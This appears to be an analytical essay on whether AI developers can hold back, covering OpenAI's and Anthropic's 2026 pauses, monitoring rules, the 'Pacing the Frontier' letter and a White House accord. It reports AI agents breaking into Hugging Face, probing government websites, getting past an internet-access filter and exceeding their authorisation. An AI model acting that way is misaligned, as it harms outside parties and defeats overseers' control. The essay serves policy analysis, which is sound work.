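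Meta's licence banned military uses of Llama, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of the models for military intelligence work. Meta correctly said that this use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to enforce the licence against a foreign army, although it could sue some companies for breaking the terms.

Retraining can also remove a slant that outsiders dislike. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects that are sensitive in China, and in 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to discuss them. The original developer's choices still affect everyone who uses the model unchanged, and most people will not bother to retrain it. Premise 3 therefore weakens after publication but does not fail. It is weakest for the people a careful developer worries about most, because they have the strongest reason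 to remove the model's safeguards.

Publishing a model also reduces what other companies achieve by holding back. If a developer withholds a model because criminals could use it for hacking, but a rival publishes one that is just as good at hacking, criminals can use the rival's model instead. Theft has the same result as publication, but without the developer's consent, which is one reason Anthropic gave protecting its weights as a purpose of its delay in late 2026.

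### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that developers can hold back is that OpenAI has done so. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped running its most capable models on research computers where the models could run code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could restart. Many tasks involving Astra, its next flagship model, were still on hold on 18 August.

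For two weeks, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, while it tried smaller runs and checked how the models behaved. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

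Stricter rules now apply to the work that resumed. OpenAI monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing, and expects staff to halt the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. This lasting overhead may be better evidence of restraint than the two-week delay, because a company can make up a short delay by working faster afterwards.

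Anthropic, which had found less serious incidents of its own, said on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. It had also paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's new safeguards did not prevent another failure. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October.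 In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions are strong evidence against the idea that competition leaves a developer no choice, because OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product while its rivals were close behind. The decisions are weaker evidence that good intentions were the reason, since OpenAI acted after its systems had attacked outsiders. A purely selfish owner might also have stopped, for fear of lawsuits and lost customers. California's attorney general did sue OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and the company called the suit unfair.

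#### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay later in the year is a better test of intentions. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

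Some of this work was in Anthropic's commercial interest because it helped protect the company's most valuable property, its model weights, from theft. But an owner who cared only about revenue could have fixed the problems while training went ahead.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. That gives a rough idea of how much freedom a developer has to hold back. A company three months ahead can wait six weeks and stay in front, but if it waits six months it will probably fall behind. It may still have plenty of customers, but it loses influence over what the most capable model in the world is like, which was a careful company's reason for building such models.

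The same reasoning explains why Anthropic made its policy on pausing depend on having a lead. But if only the leader is in a position to be careful, a careful company has to race until it leads, and each month it gains puts more pressure on the others.

### Calls for a common limit

Developers say they cannot set the pace alone. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face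 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game with two firms.

Amodei developed the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
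2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone's permission. Amodei wrote that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is the obvious obstacle. It exists partly to protect customers by stopping rivals from agreeing to produce less, so it may also prevent companies from agreeing to restrain one another for safety.

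Altman agreed and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about accidents inside a laboratory, and OpenAI's agents were still inside one when they attacked Hugging Face.

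The governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. There was some reason for this suspicion, because Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, and a Chinese official could fairly ask why his country should slow down under a plan meant to keep it behind.

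On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. These measures do not limit how fast a company may develop its models, but they could make a later limit easier to agree on, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can check whether its rivals have.

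#### The charge of self-interest

Some critics doubt the developers' motives. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down, and he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, who argued that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and shut others out.

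A leading developer gains from a limit that applies to everyone. If a company is three months ahead of a rival and both wait for two months, it keeps its three-month lead, but if it waits alone, its lead shrinks to one month. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to ask for a common limit. A leader who cared only about safety would ask for the same thing, for the same reason, so the proposal is poor evidence of motive. The claim that a developer loses ground by waiting alone is also true even if the developer making it stands to gain.

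A developer's voluntary sacrifices are more revealing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of Anthropic's recent conduct, mentions that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost a large part of a several-month lead as a result. If he is right, that was a bigger sacrifice than the delay he announced in November.

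Tech Trenches is more sceptical about the November delay, for good reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and the company will decide for itself when it has done enough. Its prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. Anthropic still released two new models on 9 November, ten days before it sold shares. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, which also suggests that Anthropic could have waited longer.

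METR may be able to answer part of this criticism. Anthropic agreed in October to admit it as an evaluator, and in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An evaluator that can measure this from inside the company could presumably also check whether a training run had stopped, if it were free to publish the answer.

#### Fourteen days

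In the November essay, Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. He wants to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can study it. Anthropic immediately adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety research.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks this is absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, as he supposes they might, the rule would delay progress by at most 84 days. The delay would probably be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait and so lose only the new model's advantage over it.

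The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly measures the difference between what Amodei thinks is safe and what he is willing to do alone. Competition may explain most of the gap. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and says it may lengthen the period, so caution about an untried rule could also explain some of it.

Rivals have not waited for Anthropic. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that one of its managers had talked in September about early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also released models in those weeks, so the releases alone don't show that it was careful and Google careless. Google, too, could adopt a waiting period without anyone's permission, but unless Congress requires one, any company that waits will depend on its rivals choosing to do the same.
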